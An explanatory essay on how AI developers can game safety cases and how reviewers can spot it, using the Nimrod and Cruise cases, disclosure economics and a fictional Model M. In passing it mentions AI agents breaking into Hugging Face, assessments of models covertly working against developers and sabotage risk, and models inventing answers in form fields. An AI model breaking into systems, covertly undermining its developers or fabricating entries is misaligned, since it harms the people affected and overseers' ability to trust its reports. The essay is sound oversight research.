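# Whether developers can game safety cases, and how reviewers can tell

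## What a safety case is and how one can mislead

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write them in industries where one failure can kill many people, such as offshore oil, railways, nuclear power and military aviation. International standards also recommend them for road vehicles and for the management of radioactive waste, according to *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018). Safety cases are meant to make the people responsible for a dangerous system explain why they think it is safe, in enough detail for someone else to challenge their reasoning.

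Researchers and companies now want to do the same for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that the system does not pose unacceptable risk. A system can meet either standard and still go wrong. Somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and a safety case is meant to inform that decision.

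The developer usually writes the safety case and also wants it approved, which is a conflict of interest. A skilled author might produce a case that misleads as a whole even though every part looks correct. Gaming a safety case means deliberately shaping it to win approval that a full and fair account would not win.

### The parts of a safety case

The top-level claim is the single statement about safety that everything else in the case has to support. Authors normally break it into smaller claims that they can support separately. The evidence consists of things like test results, logs and expert judgements. The argument is the reasoning for why this evidence, if it is sound, makes the claim believable. Even when a test result is good, for example, someone has to argue that the test resembles real use. The argument is easy to overlook because a good result seems convincing on its own.

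A defeater is a specific reason to doubt part of a safety case, whether a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. Conscientious authors write down and answer the defeaters they can think of, and reviewers look for others. Many authors draw the whole case as a diagram, often in a format called Goal Structuring Notation, in which boxes for claims branch downwards until they reach boxes for evidence.

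The developer's staff or consultants may write the case. The managers, regulators or independent assessors who must approve the system read it. The people who rely on it most, such as an aircraft's crew or the public, may never see it. Regulators can prescribe the general form of the document, but the applicant generally remains free to select or invent the methods, as *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* explains for aviation. Much of the worry about gaming comes from that freedom.

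### A fictional case: Model M

Suppose a developer wants to release a language model, Model M, to the public. The developer has trained it to refuse harmful requests, added a filter that blocks suspicious exchanges, and assigned staff to monitor accounts. The developer's top-level claim is that Model M, with these safeguards, gives novices no material help with serious cyberattacks. Four smaller claims support it.

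| The developer claims that | Evidence in the file | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The tests cover the main ways a novice could use the model in an attack | A list of attack types, with reasons for including each | The list leaves out attacks that a user splits into many innocent-looking requests |
| 2. Novices with Model M do no better than novices with a search engine | A trial with volunteers on simulated networks | Each volunteer had one afternoon, and a real attacker has months |
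| 3. The safeguards withstand people who try to get round them | A report by outside testers whom the developer hired | The testers worked on an earlier version of the filter |
| 4. Staff detect and stop any misuse that gets through | Monitoring logs and response times | The logs contain only the misuse that staff detected |

The argument is that if all four claims hold, the top-level claim follows. It looks reasonable, and a busy reader could accept it. None of the defeaters proves that Model M is dangerous, but each gives a reviewer a question to ask the developer, who may have a good answer.

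### How AI developers use safety cases now

The practice is young and has moved quickly in 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model is trained by trying tasks and receiving rewards for success. Ideally, OpenAI wrote, this documentation would meet the standard of a safety case. The company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

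The statement followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The statement's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practice and incident investigation. The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that they apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment. They would therefore not cover a case like Model M's.

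OpenAI also proposed that several senior people, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review each safety case, and that each of them have the power to veto the training run, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (2026). Under the proposal, the executives in charge of the run would answer for the case in their performance reviews. The veto gives reviewers power, but all the reviewers listed work for the company that wants to train the model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), would have added the board and members of the technical staff. He called the guidelines a good aspirational list but doubted that carrying out every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

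By 18 November OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had already introduced. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) it wrote that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and from there to the public. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI signed agreements that month with four independent assessors and described their first assessments as "complementing our safety cases". One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims about whether models could covertly work against their developers, including the claims that training did not incentivise such behaviour and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The claims have the same form as those in the Model M table, but Apollo will publish its own reports on them, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information.

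Google DeepMind has also produced a safety case, and outside reviewers have examined it. Governments influence developers' safety practices through legal duties. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices align with California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice.

### Error, bias and gaming

For the third claim about Model M, the outside testers worked on an earlier version of the filter. This could have happened in at least three ways. Nobody may have checked the version number, which would be an error. The team may have noticed but not tested again because it felt sure the new filter could only be better. This would be confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and credit evidence for what one already believes. Or the team may have gamed the safety case by testing the new filter, seeing it fail, and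 including the old report instead.

The reviewer receives the same pages whether the mismatch is an honest mistake or deliberate, which limits what anyone can conclude about motive from the document. It also makes the first part of the job simpler, because a reviewer who finds the mismatch can refuse to accept the claim without proving intent. Intent matters afterwards, because a deliberate substitution casts doubt on everything else the same people selected, while an honest mistake over a version number casts doubt on only one piece of evidence.

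The boundaries are not perfectly sharp. For example, a team might skip a test because it suspects what the result would be. The team hasn't hidden a finding, since none exists, but if it skipped the test to keep bad results out of the safety case, it has deliberately shaped the case, which counts as gaming.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel, most likely an overflow from air-to-air refuelling, had touched a hot-air duct inside the fuselage. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before.

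*Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the 2009 report of the official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave, describes in its executive summary how that document was produced. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the work and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The duct was on the list of hazards, as H73, but BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was among them. The project team signed off the work and later categorised H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

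Most of this did not require dishonesty. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. This was organisation-wide confirmation bias, and Haddon-Cave also found many ordinary errors.

Haddon-Cave concluded that at the Nimrod handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the misleading impression that it had completed the task and "deliberately did not disclose" to the ministry how many hazards were still unresolved. This makes Nimrod an example of strategic omission, leaving something out because it would weaken the case, rather than an honest failure. The omission took very little skill. Haddon-Cave criticised both the project team and QinetiQ for failing to read the reports properly, which suggests that careful readers could have found the gap. If BAE Systems had been candid,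 the case would still have been full of errors, but its readers might have refused to sign it. Haddon-Cave judged that with proper skill and care, the people drawing up the case would have identified the fire risk, and the aircraft would not have been lost.

### The objection at full strength

The Nimrod case was clumsy. A capable developer who set out to mislead could do so much more effectively, because whoever writes a safety case controls nearly everything the reader sees.

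The developer chooses the top-level claim and can word it narrowly. "Novices" excludes moderately skilled attackers, whom Model M may help most. "Served with these safeguards" excludes anyone who steals the model and runs it without them. The developer also sets the threshold for "material". The claim could therefore be true even if releasing the model was a bad idea.

The author also chooses the evidence, and can run several trials and report the most reassuring one. The author's choice of argument directs the reader's attention, so someone checking four claims about Model M may never ask whether there should have been a fifth. Such a file can mislead even if every sentence in it passes a fact-check. The reviewer has only the file, and the developer learns from each rejection what reviewers look for.

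Good form then leads readers to trust a safety case more than its content warrants. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) passed on a list of traps from the safety researcher Tim Kelly. In one, complex coloured diagrams make both their makers and their viewers overconfident. In another, the author writes in a single box that "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and refers the reader to a separate log, which shows a less tidy picture. An author who looked for few hazards can write that sentence honestly, because it covers only the hazards that were "identified".

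An audit may not catch this either. Haddon-Cave cited a former railway inspector who told the earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors had "tended to chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. If reviewers work this way, a polished safety case is worse than none, because it makes an open question look settled. Haddon-Cave made the same point about the military regime before his review, saying that its safety cases had become "positively dangerous" and had lulled people into a false sense of security.

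### The critics, and the alternatives

The best-known critic of safety cases is Nancy Leveson, a system safety engineer at MIT. One of her main complaints in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) is confirmation bias, because people whose task is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that a case free of this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce. Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. The *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* singled out this claim as the one that had drawn particular attention. The comparison alone shows little, since drilling for oil at sea would be dangerous under any system of regulation.

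In a 2014 mailing-list exchange with the engineer Matthew Squair, she explained that her criticism applies to regimes in which the regulated company itself determines how to meet a safety goal, not to final reports on work done under prescriptive rules. AI developers now determine for themselves how to meet safety goals.

Not everyone in the field sees the bias. A contributor to the same list wrote in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* that companies present the same cases for the same equipment to aviation certifiers and to safety-case assessors. The contributor saw no systematic difference in how the assessors approach them, though this is one informed practitioner's impression. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases, reject some objections as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only write the case at the end of a project, but they accept that confirmation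 bias is a credible risk. They add that hardly anyone has established whether most other safety activities work or justify their cost.

The choice depends on what would replace safety cases, and one candidate is prescriptive regulation. Penny, Eaton and colleagues illustrate the difference with a cliff. A goal-based rule requires that people "shall be prevented from falling over the edge", and a prescriptive rule requires a rail one metre high. The prescriptive rule is much easier to inspect, but an owner can easily satisfy it without making anyone safer, for instance by putting up a flimsy rail, and never has to explain why a rail suits that cliff. *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov, 2021) recounts how the inquiry into the destruction of the Piper Alpha oil rig concluded in 1990 that compliance with detailed prescriptive regulations had not been enough to ensure safety. Prescriptive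 standards can also introduce biases. The mailing-list contributor who saw no bias in safety-case assessment thought that one software standard made it too easy to reuse old software by declaring it "proven in use".

Another option is to publish test results without an argument. Suppose Model M's developer reported only that volunteers with the model did no better than volunteers with a search engine. The developer would still have chosen the test, the volunteers and the time limit, but it would not have committed to a claim about what the result means. Readers would infer from "these volunteers failed in an afternoon" that "novices cannot do this", and if that turned out to be false, the developer could point out that it had never said so. In a safety case, the developer has to write that inference down, so reviewers can challenge it.

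This is a good reply to Leveson, but it depends on the reviewer attacking the case. A reader who skims is probably worse off with a safety case than with a bare score, because the score comes with less persuasion. In that exchange, Squair advised treating "the system is safe" as a scientific hypothesis, to be challenged with independent methods and evidence before anyone accepts it. He added that he would have more faith in a case if its author argued instead that the system was unsafe. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly, and his remedy is similar. He recommended that the Ministry of Defence keep them, have the people who fly and maintain the aircraft help write them, and rename them "Risk Cases".

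## Finding what has been left out

A reviewer can check each sentence in a safety case against its evidence, but can't do this for a finding that was left out. Suppose Model M's developer ran a second trial in which novices did much better with the model, and omitted it from the safety case. The reviewer would have to work out from the rest of the file whether anything was missing. Economists have studied a similar problem since the early 1980s, in which sellers may withhold information from buyers, and their results are a good guide to what a reviewer should ask for.

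### Why silence should count against the developer

Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) explains the idea with boxes of apples. A buyer knows that a box holds at most 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller can say as little as he likes but cannot lie, because the buyer can count the apples after the sale and hold him to his word. If the label reads "at least six apples", the buyer concludes that the box contains exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" to get a higher price. By the same reasoning, the buyer concludes that a box with no label is empty. The seller can foresee this, so he may as well state the true number.

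Economists call this process unravelling. Sellers with the best goods disclose their quality first. Buyers then think worse of the sellers who stay silent, so the next-best sellers disclose too, and this continues down to the seller with nothing good to report.

Milgrom (1981) reached the same result in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman who can report or conceal each piece of data he has about a product, but cannot misreport any. In equilibrium, when neither side could do better by changing its behaviour, the buyer assumes that anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything. Milgrom also meant the model to cover regulated firms and their regulators.

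If a developer has a result but leaves it out of the safety case, reviewers should assume that it is bad. For example, if reviewers know that Model M's developer measured how much the model helps moderately skilled attackers, but the file covers only novices, they should treat the missing result as unfavourable until the developer produces it. A developer with a good result can correct that assumption by sending it.

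Many studies note that unravelling is often incomplete in real markets. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) gives the example of nutrition labels, which makers of healthy food tend to volunteer and makers of unhealthy food often don't. AI suppliers can likewise publish their favourable benchmarks and say little about safety risks.

One reason is that disclosure can do harm. Model M's developer might withhold a report because it describes a working attack or would help a competitor, and a reader cannot easily tell these motives from a wish to hide a failure. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, model this harm as a cost that the sender knows and the reader can only guess at. When they fitted the model to companies' earnings forecasts, they found that companies voluntarily disclosed a substantial amount of bad news, which the classic models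 without random costs would rule out. So silence is evidence of bad news, but weaker evidence than in the apple box example.

### When the reader does not know whether the evidence exists

The more serious problem for reviewers is Milgrom's explicit assumption that the buyer can verify both the facts the salesman reports and the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggested that in a more realistic model, the buyer would not know how many pieces of data the salesman has, and left that model for others.

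In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why company managers withhold information that would move the share price without affecting future earnings. As Bertomeu and colleagues describe the mechanism, a manager with bad news can pretend to have no information because outsiders cannot verify that claim. Reviewers face a similar problem because they often do not know whether the developer ran the test at all, whereas the buyer of apples knew that the seller had counted them.

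This changes how much silence reveals, and the mathematics gives the size of the change. Let q be the probability that the developer has no result to disclose. Let τ be the threshold below which a developer who does have a result keeps it back. If disclosure costs nothing, the threshold satisfies

q(μ − τ) = (1 − q) ∫ F(x) dx,

where μ is the average result, F(x) is the share of results at or below x, and the integral runs from the lowest possible result up to τ. The left side reflects developers who are silent because they know nothing, and the right side reflects developers who are silent because they know something bad. The threshold is where the two balance.

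Suppose a test gives Model M a safety score between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely beforehand. The solution to the equation is then τ = 100 × √q / (1 + √q). If the reader is certain that the developer ran the test, q is zero and the developer discloses everything, as in the apple example. If there is a 10% chance that nobody ran the test, the developer can hide any score below 24. At 50% it can hide any score below 41, and at 90% any score below 49.

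The threshold below which a developer withholds its score is also the reader's best estimate of the score when none is reported. If there is a 50% chance that the developer ran the test, that estimate is about 41, a little below the average of 50. This is unfair to a developer who never ran the test and generous to one who ran it and scored 5, whose bad result stays hidden even though the reader reasoned correctly.

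A developer's later behaviour sometimes reveals that it withheld evidence. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, suggest that outsiders can infer withholding when bad news reaches investors independently and managers then promptly disclose information showing that it is less bad than feared, because the managers must already have had that information. The equivalent for Model M would be a journalist reporting that the filter fails in Portuguese, and the developer replying the next morning with a detailed study from last spring showing that it fails only sometimes. A reviewer should then ask what other evidence the developer had last spring.

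### Three clean results, out of how many?

The most common form of strategic omission is to run many tests and report only the ones that went well. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Model M is unsafe. The developer can run independent tests, each of which comes back clean 60% of the time if the model is unsafe and 95% of the time if it is safe.

The developer shows three clean results. An unsafe model would produce three in a row with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216, and a safe one with probability 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.857. Since the reviewer began at even odds, the probability that the model is unsafe is now 0.216 / (0.216 + 0.857), or about 20%. This figure is correct if the developer ran only three tests.

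Now suppose the developer ran ten tests and picked three clean ones to show. An unsafe model would produce at least three clean results almost 99% of the time, and a safe model would practically always do so. The reviewer therefore learns almost nothing from the three results, and the probability that the model is safe stays near 50%. The pages in the file are the same as they would be if the developer had run only three tests and all three had come back clean.

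| What happened | Probability that Model M is unsafe |
|---|---|
| The developer ran three tests and all were clean | 20% |
| The developer ran ten and picked three clean ones | 50% |
| The reviewer sees three clean results and thinks the two cases above equally likely | 39% |
| The developer ran ten and showed all ten, all clean | 1% |
| The developer ran ten and showed all ten, nine clean | 11% |
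| The developer ran ten and showed all ten, eight clean | 62% |

A complete record of ten tests with one failure is better evidence of safety than three passes known to be the complete record. The chance that the model is unsafe is 11% in the first case and 20% in the second. The ten-test record is also much better evidence than three passes when reviewers don't know whether other results were left out. Reviewers who react badly to any visible failure will wrongly prefer the three passes, even though a safe model would fail at least one of ten tests about 40% of the time.

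The table also shows why developers are tempted to hide failures. Each clean result multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.6/0.95, or about 0.63, while each failure multiplies them by 0.4/0.05, or 8. One failure therefore cancels out four to five clean results, and a developer with two failures out of ten gains far more by hiding them than by running a few more tests.

The 50% figure assumes that the reviewer expected to see only three results, perhaps because the template had room for three. Milgrom also analysed this case, in which the buyer can take in only a fixed number of observations. The salesman reports his most favourable ones, and the buyer knows that the rest are no better. If the reviewer knows that the developer could have shown all ten results, the reviewer can infer that the other seven failed, because the developer would have included a fourth clean result. On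 these numbers, the model is almost certainly unsafe.

*Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) models a sender who can drop any part of a dataset before showing it to a reader, who does not know how much data the sender started with. Dropping data still counts against the sender, because the reader can see how much is left. Given a limit on how many results a developer could plausibly have collected, one who shows a thousand could have discarded fewer than one who shows three. A large number of results therefore gives a reviewer some reassurance if there is a realistic limit on how many tests the developer could have run. Automated tests of a language model can run by the thousand overnight, so the limit is high and the same number of results is less reassuring.

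These figures also treat the tests as independent. Ten tests that miss the same problems provide much less evidence than ten independent ones, even if the developer reports every result.

### Cruise's crash reports

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors controlled. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

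Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next day, when the company briefed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The written report Cruise sent NHTSA that day described the collision but left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. In September 2024, NHTSA announced that Cruise would pay $1.5 million over its incomplete reports. In November, the Department of Justice announced that the company had admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and would pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

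Despite the fines, it is not entirely clear how deliberate the omission was. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had meant to rely on a video of the crash, rather than describe it themselves, in meetings with officials. The internet connection was poor, and nobody described the dragging aloud. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, and said the evidence it had seen did not establish an intent to mislead. Cruise's later criminal admission is hard to reconcile with the most lenient reading of those findings.

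The regulators knew that Cruise had video and sensor logs of the whole event, so by the apple-box reasoning they could have treated any omission as suspicious. But they had no reason to suspect that the car had moved a second time, because the written account seemed to end naturally when it hit the pedestrian. A form that required a separate entry for everything the vehicle did between the first impact and the arrival of help would have made the gap visible or forced someone at Cruise to write something false. Because Cruise had a duty to report the crash, prosecutors could treat an omission as a false report, a power that a voluntary safety case does not automatically give anyone.

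### Making omissions inspectable

The theory implies that a reviewer can change how much is known about which evidence exists and what consequences the developer faces for staying silent. Developers will always leave some things out, often for good reasons, so the aim is to make each omission inspectable. An inspectable omission is a gap that the file records, along with the reason for it and the person responsible, so that a reader can question it.

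The most useful tool is a register where the developer lists each test before running it. Each entry gives the claim the test bears on, the exact version of the model and safeguards, what would count as a failure, and the date. The entry stays in the register even if the team abandons the test halfway. If the register lists ten tests and the safety case cites three, the reviewer knows to ask about the other seven.

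Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* models investors who may learn whether a firm has received information, but not what the information is. The firm withholds information that falls below a threshold, and the more likely investors are to learn whether it has any, the lower that threshold is. A register similarly lets reviewers learn whether a developer has results, so it would put pressure on the developer to produce them even if the register contained none.

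A register covers only what the developer chose to test, so reviewers also need a list of required entries written by someone other than the developer. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) offers a starting point, a list of what developers could report to governments and others. It includes the results of internal and external safety evaluations, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and "near misses" in which harm did not materialise. It also includes occasions when internal procedures were ineffective or the company had not adopted them, which is information that few developers would volunteer.

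For each required entry, the developer either supplies the evidence or marks the entry "not done", "withheld" or "not applicable", with a reason and a named owner. Part of the list for Model M might look like this.

| Required entry | Developer's answer | Reason and owner | What the reviewer asks next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial with moderately skilled attackers | Not done | No time before release; head of evaluations | Why release before doing it, and does the claim exclude these users? |
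| Attack split into innocent-looking requests | Done: one failure, then a pass | Both results attached; safeguards lead | What changed between the two runs? |
| Test of the filter version that will ship | Withheld | Report describes a bypass that still works; security lead | Which outsider has read it, and what did they conclude? |
| Theft of the model | Not applicable | The claim covers only the served model; product lead | Who assesses the risk that this claim leaves out? |

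The labels matter because they remove the ambiguity that Dye's mechanism depends on. When a developer says nothing about a test, the reader has to guess whether it exists. Writing "not done" when there is a bad result is a lie with someone's name beside it. Many people who would willingly leave a page out of a file would hesitate to tell that lie, and their lawyers would be even more reluctant.

If reviewers are more suspicious of withheld results than of tests that were never run, a developer with a bad result still has an incentive to say it never ran the test. Reviewers can remove most of this incentive by deciding in advance which tests each claim requires. If the claim that the safeguards work requires a trial with the shipped filter, the claim fails without that trial, whatever the reason it is missing, so the developer gains nothing by pretending the trial wasn't run. This is harsh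 on a small company that could not afford the test, but its users face the same uncertainty as they would if the company had hidden the result.

Making these entries optional would defeat the purpose. In *Never Emitted*, Syed (2026) examined 238 public records of software vulnerabilities issued by the code-hosting company GitHub. In every case, GitHub's own web page credited the person or group involved in finding or handling the flaw. The record format had an optional field for that credit, but GitHub left it empty in all 238 records while filling in two other optional fields every time. The omission could be deliberate, but Syed points out that export software that never covered the credit field would produce the same pattern. A reviewer who finds an optional field empty likewise can't tell whether there is nothing to report, someone is hiding something, or nobody wrote the code to fill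 it in.

### Checking redactions

Some omissions are justified but can't be fully explained in public. For example, a developer probably shouldn't publish a report on how to defeat Model M's filter. But readers can't tell whether a redaction hides instructions for an attack or an embarrassing failure rate. The developer can solve this by letting an outsider read the full version and say publicly whether the redactions are justified and whether the hidden passages would change the conclusion.

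In 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report, with some passages redacted, on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, saw material that the public could not and published its own review of the report's argument. Readers who can't see the redacted passages can at least learn what an informed outsider thought of the case as a whole. But a review like this is a check on omissions only if it addresses the redactions specifically. Readers can't tell from a general endorsement of the conclusion whether the developer removed dangerous instructions or a failure rate that weakens its case.

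The outsider also needs to be free to publish the answer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses assessors working inside AI companies, considers an agreement that would let the developer block publication of the findings but require it to disclose the assessment's purpose and dates. This would make the omission inspectable, because the public would know that assessors had examined, say, Model M's resistance to misuse in May, and that the developer had withheld the findings. On Grossman's reasoning, readers should then assume the worst, which gives the developer a reason to release the findings. The paper also warns of a false sense of security if people treat mere participation in an assessment as evidence that a developer's practices are adequate. Disclosing only the purpose and dates invites that mistake among readers who do not ask what happened to the findings.

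Blocking publication could be reasonable in a particular case. A reviewer can ask for the smallest redaction that serves the stated reason. If the method of an attack is the dangerous part, the developer can black out the method and leave the number of successes visible.

### How required entries fail

The easiest way to get around a required entry is to fill it with vague words. A developer can write "The team considered this risk in line with its established processes", and a reviewer in a hurry may move on. Grossman similarly pointed out that a patient can check where a doctor went to medical school, but not the claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", because nobody has defined "best". A required entry should therefore contain something that could turn out to be false, such as a date, a version number or a count of failures. Short labels can be filler too. In the wider set of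 303 vulnerability records that Syed collected, 249 listed how the flaw was discovered as "unknown", often next to a reference to the advisory that named who reported it.

A second danger is that whoever fills in the form will make something up. Staff may well use a language model to draft entries, and *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) found that a form's design can push models into inventing answers. Usman showed thirteen models a social media post with 12,400 likes and no visible replies, then asked how people were reacting, which the models had no evidence to answer. When GPT-5.5 could reply in ordinary prose, it said the evidence was missing 98% of the time. When it had to fill in a form with a required field for public sentiment, it invented an answer in all 40 trials. Ten of the thirteen models invented an answer every time they were given the form. Two of the other three, both from Anthropic,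 mostly refused to complete it.

Adding an "insufficient evidence" option helped only partly. GPT-5.5 used it every time and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 about 91% of the time, but all nine open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, still invented answers in 60% to 100% of trials. Usman also used software that restricted five open-weight models to valid entries, including that option. Over 203 trials, they never used it on the three fields where it would have meant admitting that they had no answer, but they used it twelve times on a fourth field, where it required no such admission.

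The type of box mattered too. In a second experiment, Usman gave GPT-5.5 records of customer calls that nobody had transcribed. When the model had to choose the customer's mood from a fixed list, it made one up in all 20 cases. It never made up a quotation, because it could write in the free-text box that none was available.

This is the work of one independent researcher using invented examples, and it concerns models, not compliance officers, but it suggests some precautions for safety-case templates. Every required entry should let the developer decline to answer, and every fixed list of options should have a text box beside it. Reviewers should also check which items are marked "not done". If these are all minor and the developer has a confident answer for every important item, reviewers should examine the important answers more closely.

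The most damaging failure happens before the register opens. A developer can try attacks on Model M informally, then register only the tests it expects the model to pass. The register will then show ten tests and ten clean results, and the reviewer will calculate 1% when the figure should be nearer 50%. A reviewer cannot confirm from a developer's own log that the log is complete, because the developer decides what goes in it.

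How much informal testing helps a developer depends on whether results repeat. A weakness in a filter usually remains until someone fixes it, so an attack that fails in rehearsal will probably fail again in the registered run. The developer can therefore use rehearsals to choose which tests to register. If each run's result were independent of earlier ones, the developer would gain nothing by rehearsing.

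Reviewers can make selective reporting harder by choosing some of the tests themselves and by refusing to count any unregistered result in the developer's favour. The second rule stops a developer from running fifty tests and registering only the good ones afterwards, but not from rehearsing tests privately before registering them. Still, hiding rehearsals requires more people to cooperate than leaving a page out of the safety case, since everyone who ran one has to keep quiet.

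### Using language models to look for gaps

A safety case and its supporting records can run to thousands of pages, so reviewers will want to use language models to search them for missing material. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) suggest in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that the obvious way of doing this barely works. They studied medical notes that AI software writes from recordings of consultations. A second model, which they call a judge, reads the transcript and the note and flags problems. To test the judges, the researchers built 500 pairs of notes, each made up of a correct note and a copy with a single error, either a missing fact or an added or altered one.

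Fox and colleagues measured how often a judge gave the flawed note a lower score than its correct twin. Guessing would give a rate of 0.5. Across eight designs of judge, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was something added or altered, and 0.50 to 0.63 when something was missing. In real use, a judge sees a single note with no twin to compare it with, and under that condition none of the eight could usefully separate notes with omissions from complete ones. Rewording the instructions, asking eight times and using software to optimise the prompt did not fix this. Fox and colleagues think omissions are harder to detect because they leave no text for the model to point to, as an added error does.

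Detection improved when a model first listed the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, then checked each fact against the note, rather than being asked whether anything was missing. This caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. A version that did both steps in a single prompt caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both versions often failed when the missing fact was restated elsewhere in the note.

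These improvements start from a very low base. If half of all notes had an omission, a flag from the more cautious method would mean a 90% chance that something was missing, but the absence of a flag would only lower the chance from 50% to 44%. Reviewers should follow up on whatever such a tool flags, but treat the lack of a flag as very weak evidence that a note is complete.

The main experiments used one family of models without extended reasoning. A judge from a second family did somewhat better on single notes, but it too was much worse at catching omissions than additions. The lead author works at Composo, whose own judge was among those tested and did poorly, so the main finding does not favor the company. People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a separate study in which doctors checking AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as other errors, though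 they caught only a quarter to a third of each.

Medical notes are easier to check for omissions than safety cases because the transcript records everything the note should cover. A reviewer of Model M has no such transcript. If a model draws up its list of facts from the safety case, it will find all of them there, so the check can't reveal what was left out. The list has to come from another source, such as the test register, the required entries or the raw logs, and the reviewer should finalize it before reading the developer's argument.

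## Judging whether the evidence is strong enough

A developer can report every test it ran and still have weak evidence. Suppose the file on Model M is complete, and in every trial novices with the model did no better than novices with a search engine. The reviewer has to ask how much more likely those results are if the safety claim is true than if it is false. If the volunteers had one afternoon for a task that takes a month, they would have failed whether or not the model could help, so the reviewer can learn almost nothing about the model from the results.

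### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result supports a claim. It is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A reviewer multiplies their odds on the claim before seeing the result by this ratio to get their updated odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 10 turns even odds into ten to one.

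In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), Bloomfield and Rushby recommend weighing evidence this way. The logarithm of the ratio is a measure that Good and Turing developed for codebreaking in the Second World War. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a reader may finish a file very confident in its claim only because the reader started out confident. The people who thought the Nimrod was "safe anyway" were in that position.

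Here are two trials that test the claim that Model M does not help novices. The probabilities are invented. In the weak trial, each volunteer gets an afternoon. In the strong one, a larger group gets three weeks and training in how to use the model.

| | Afternoon trial | Three-week trial |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of seeing no benefit if the model does not help | 98% | 90% |
| Chance of seeing no benefit if the model does help | 90% | 10% |
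| Likelihood ratio when the trial shows no benefit | 1.09 | 9 |
| Reviewer's confidence in the claim, starting from 50% | 52% | 90% |

The afternoon trial appeals to a developer because it will probably produce a good result whether or not the model helps volunteers. Good results from ten independent afternoon trials would raise the reviewer's confidence only to 70%, and it would take 26 to match the three-week trial. A bad result from an afternoon trial would still matter. Volunteers would show a benefit 10% of the time if the model helps and 2% if it doesn't, so a visible benefit multiplies the odds against the claim by five.

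Nobody knows these probabilities exactly. Bloomfield and Rushby don't want a rigid numerical pass mark, and they expect assessors to apply the idea mostly informally. The exercise is useful because estimating the second row of the table requires imagining how a dangerous model could have produced the same result. A reviewer can ask the developer for its estimate and then ask an outside expert whether it is believable.

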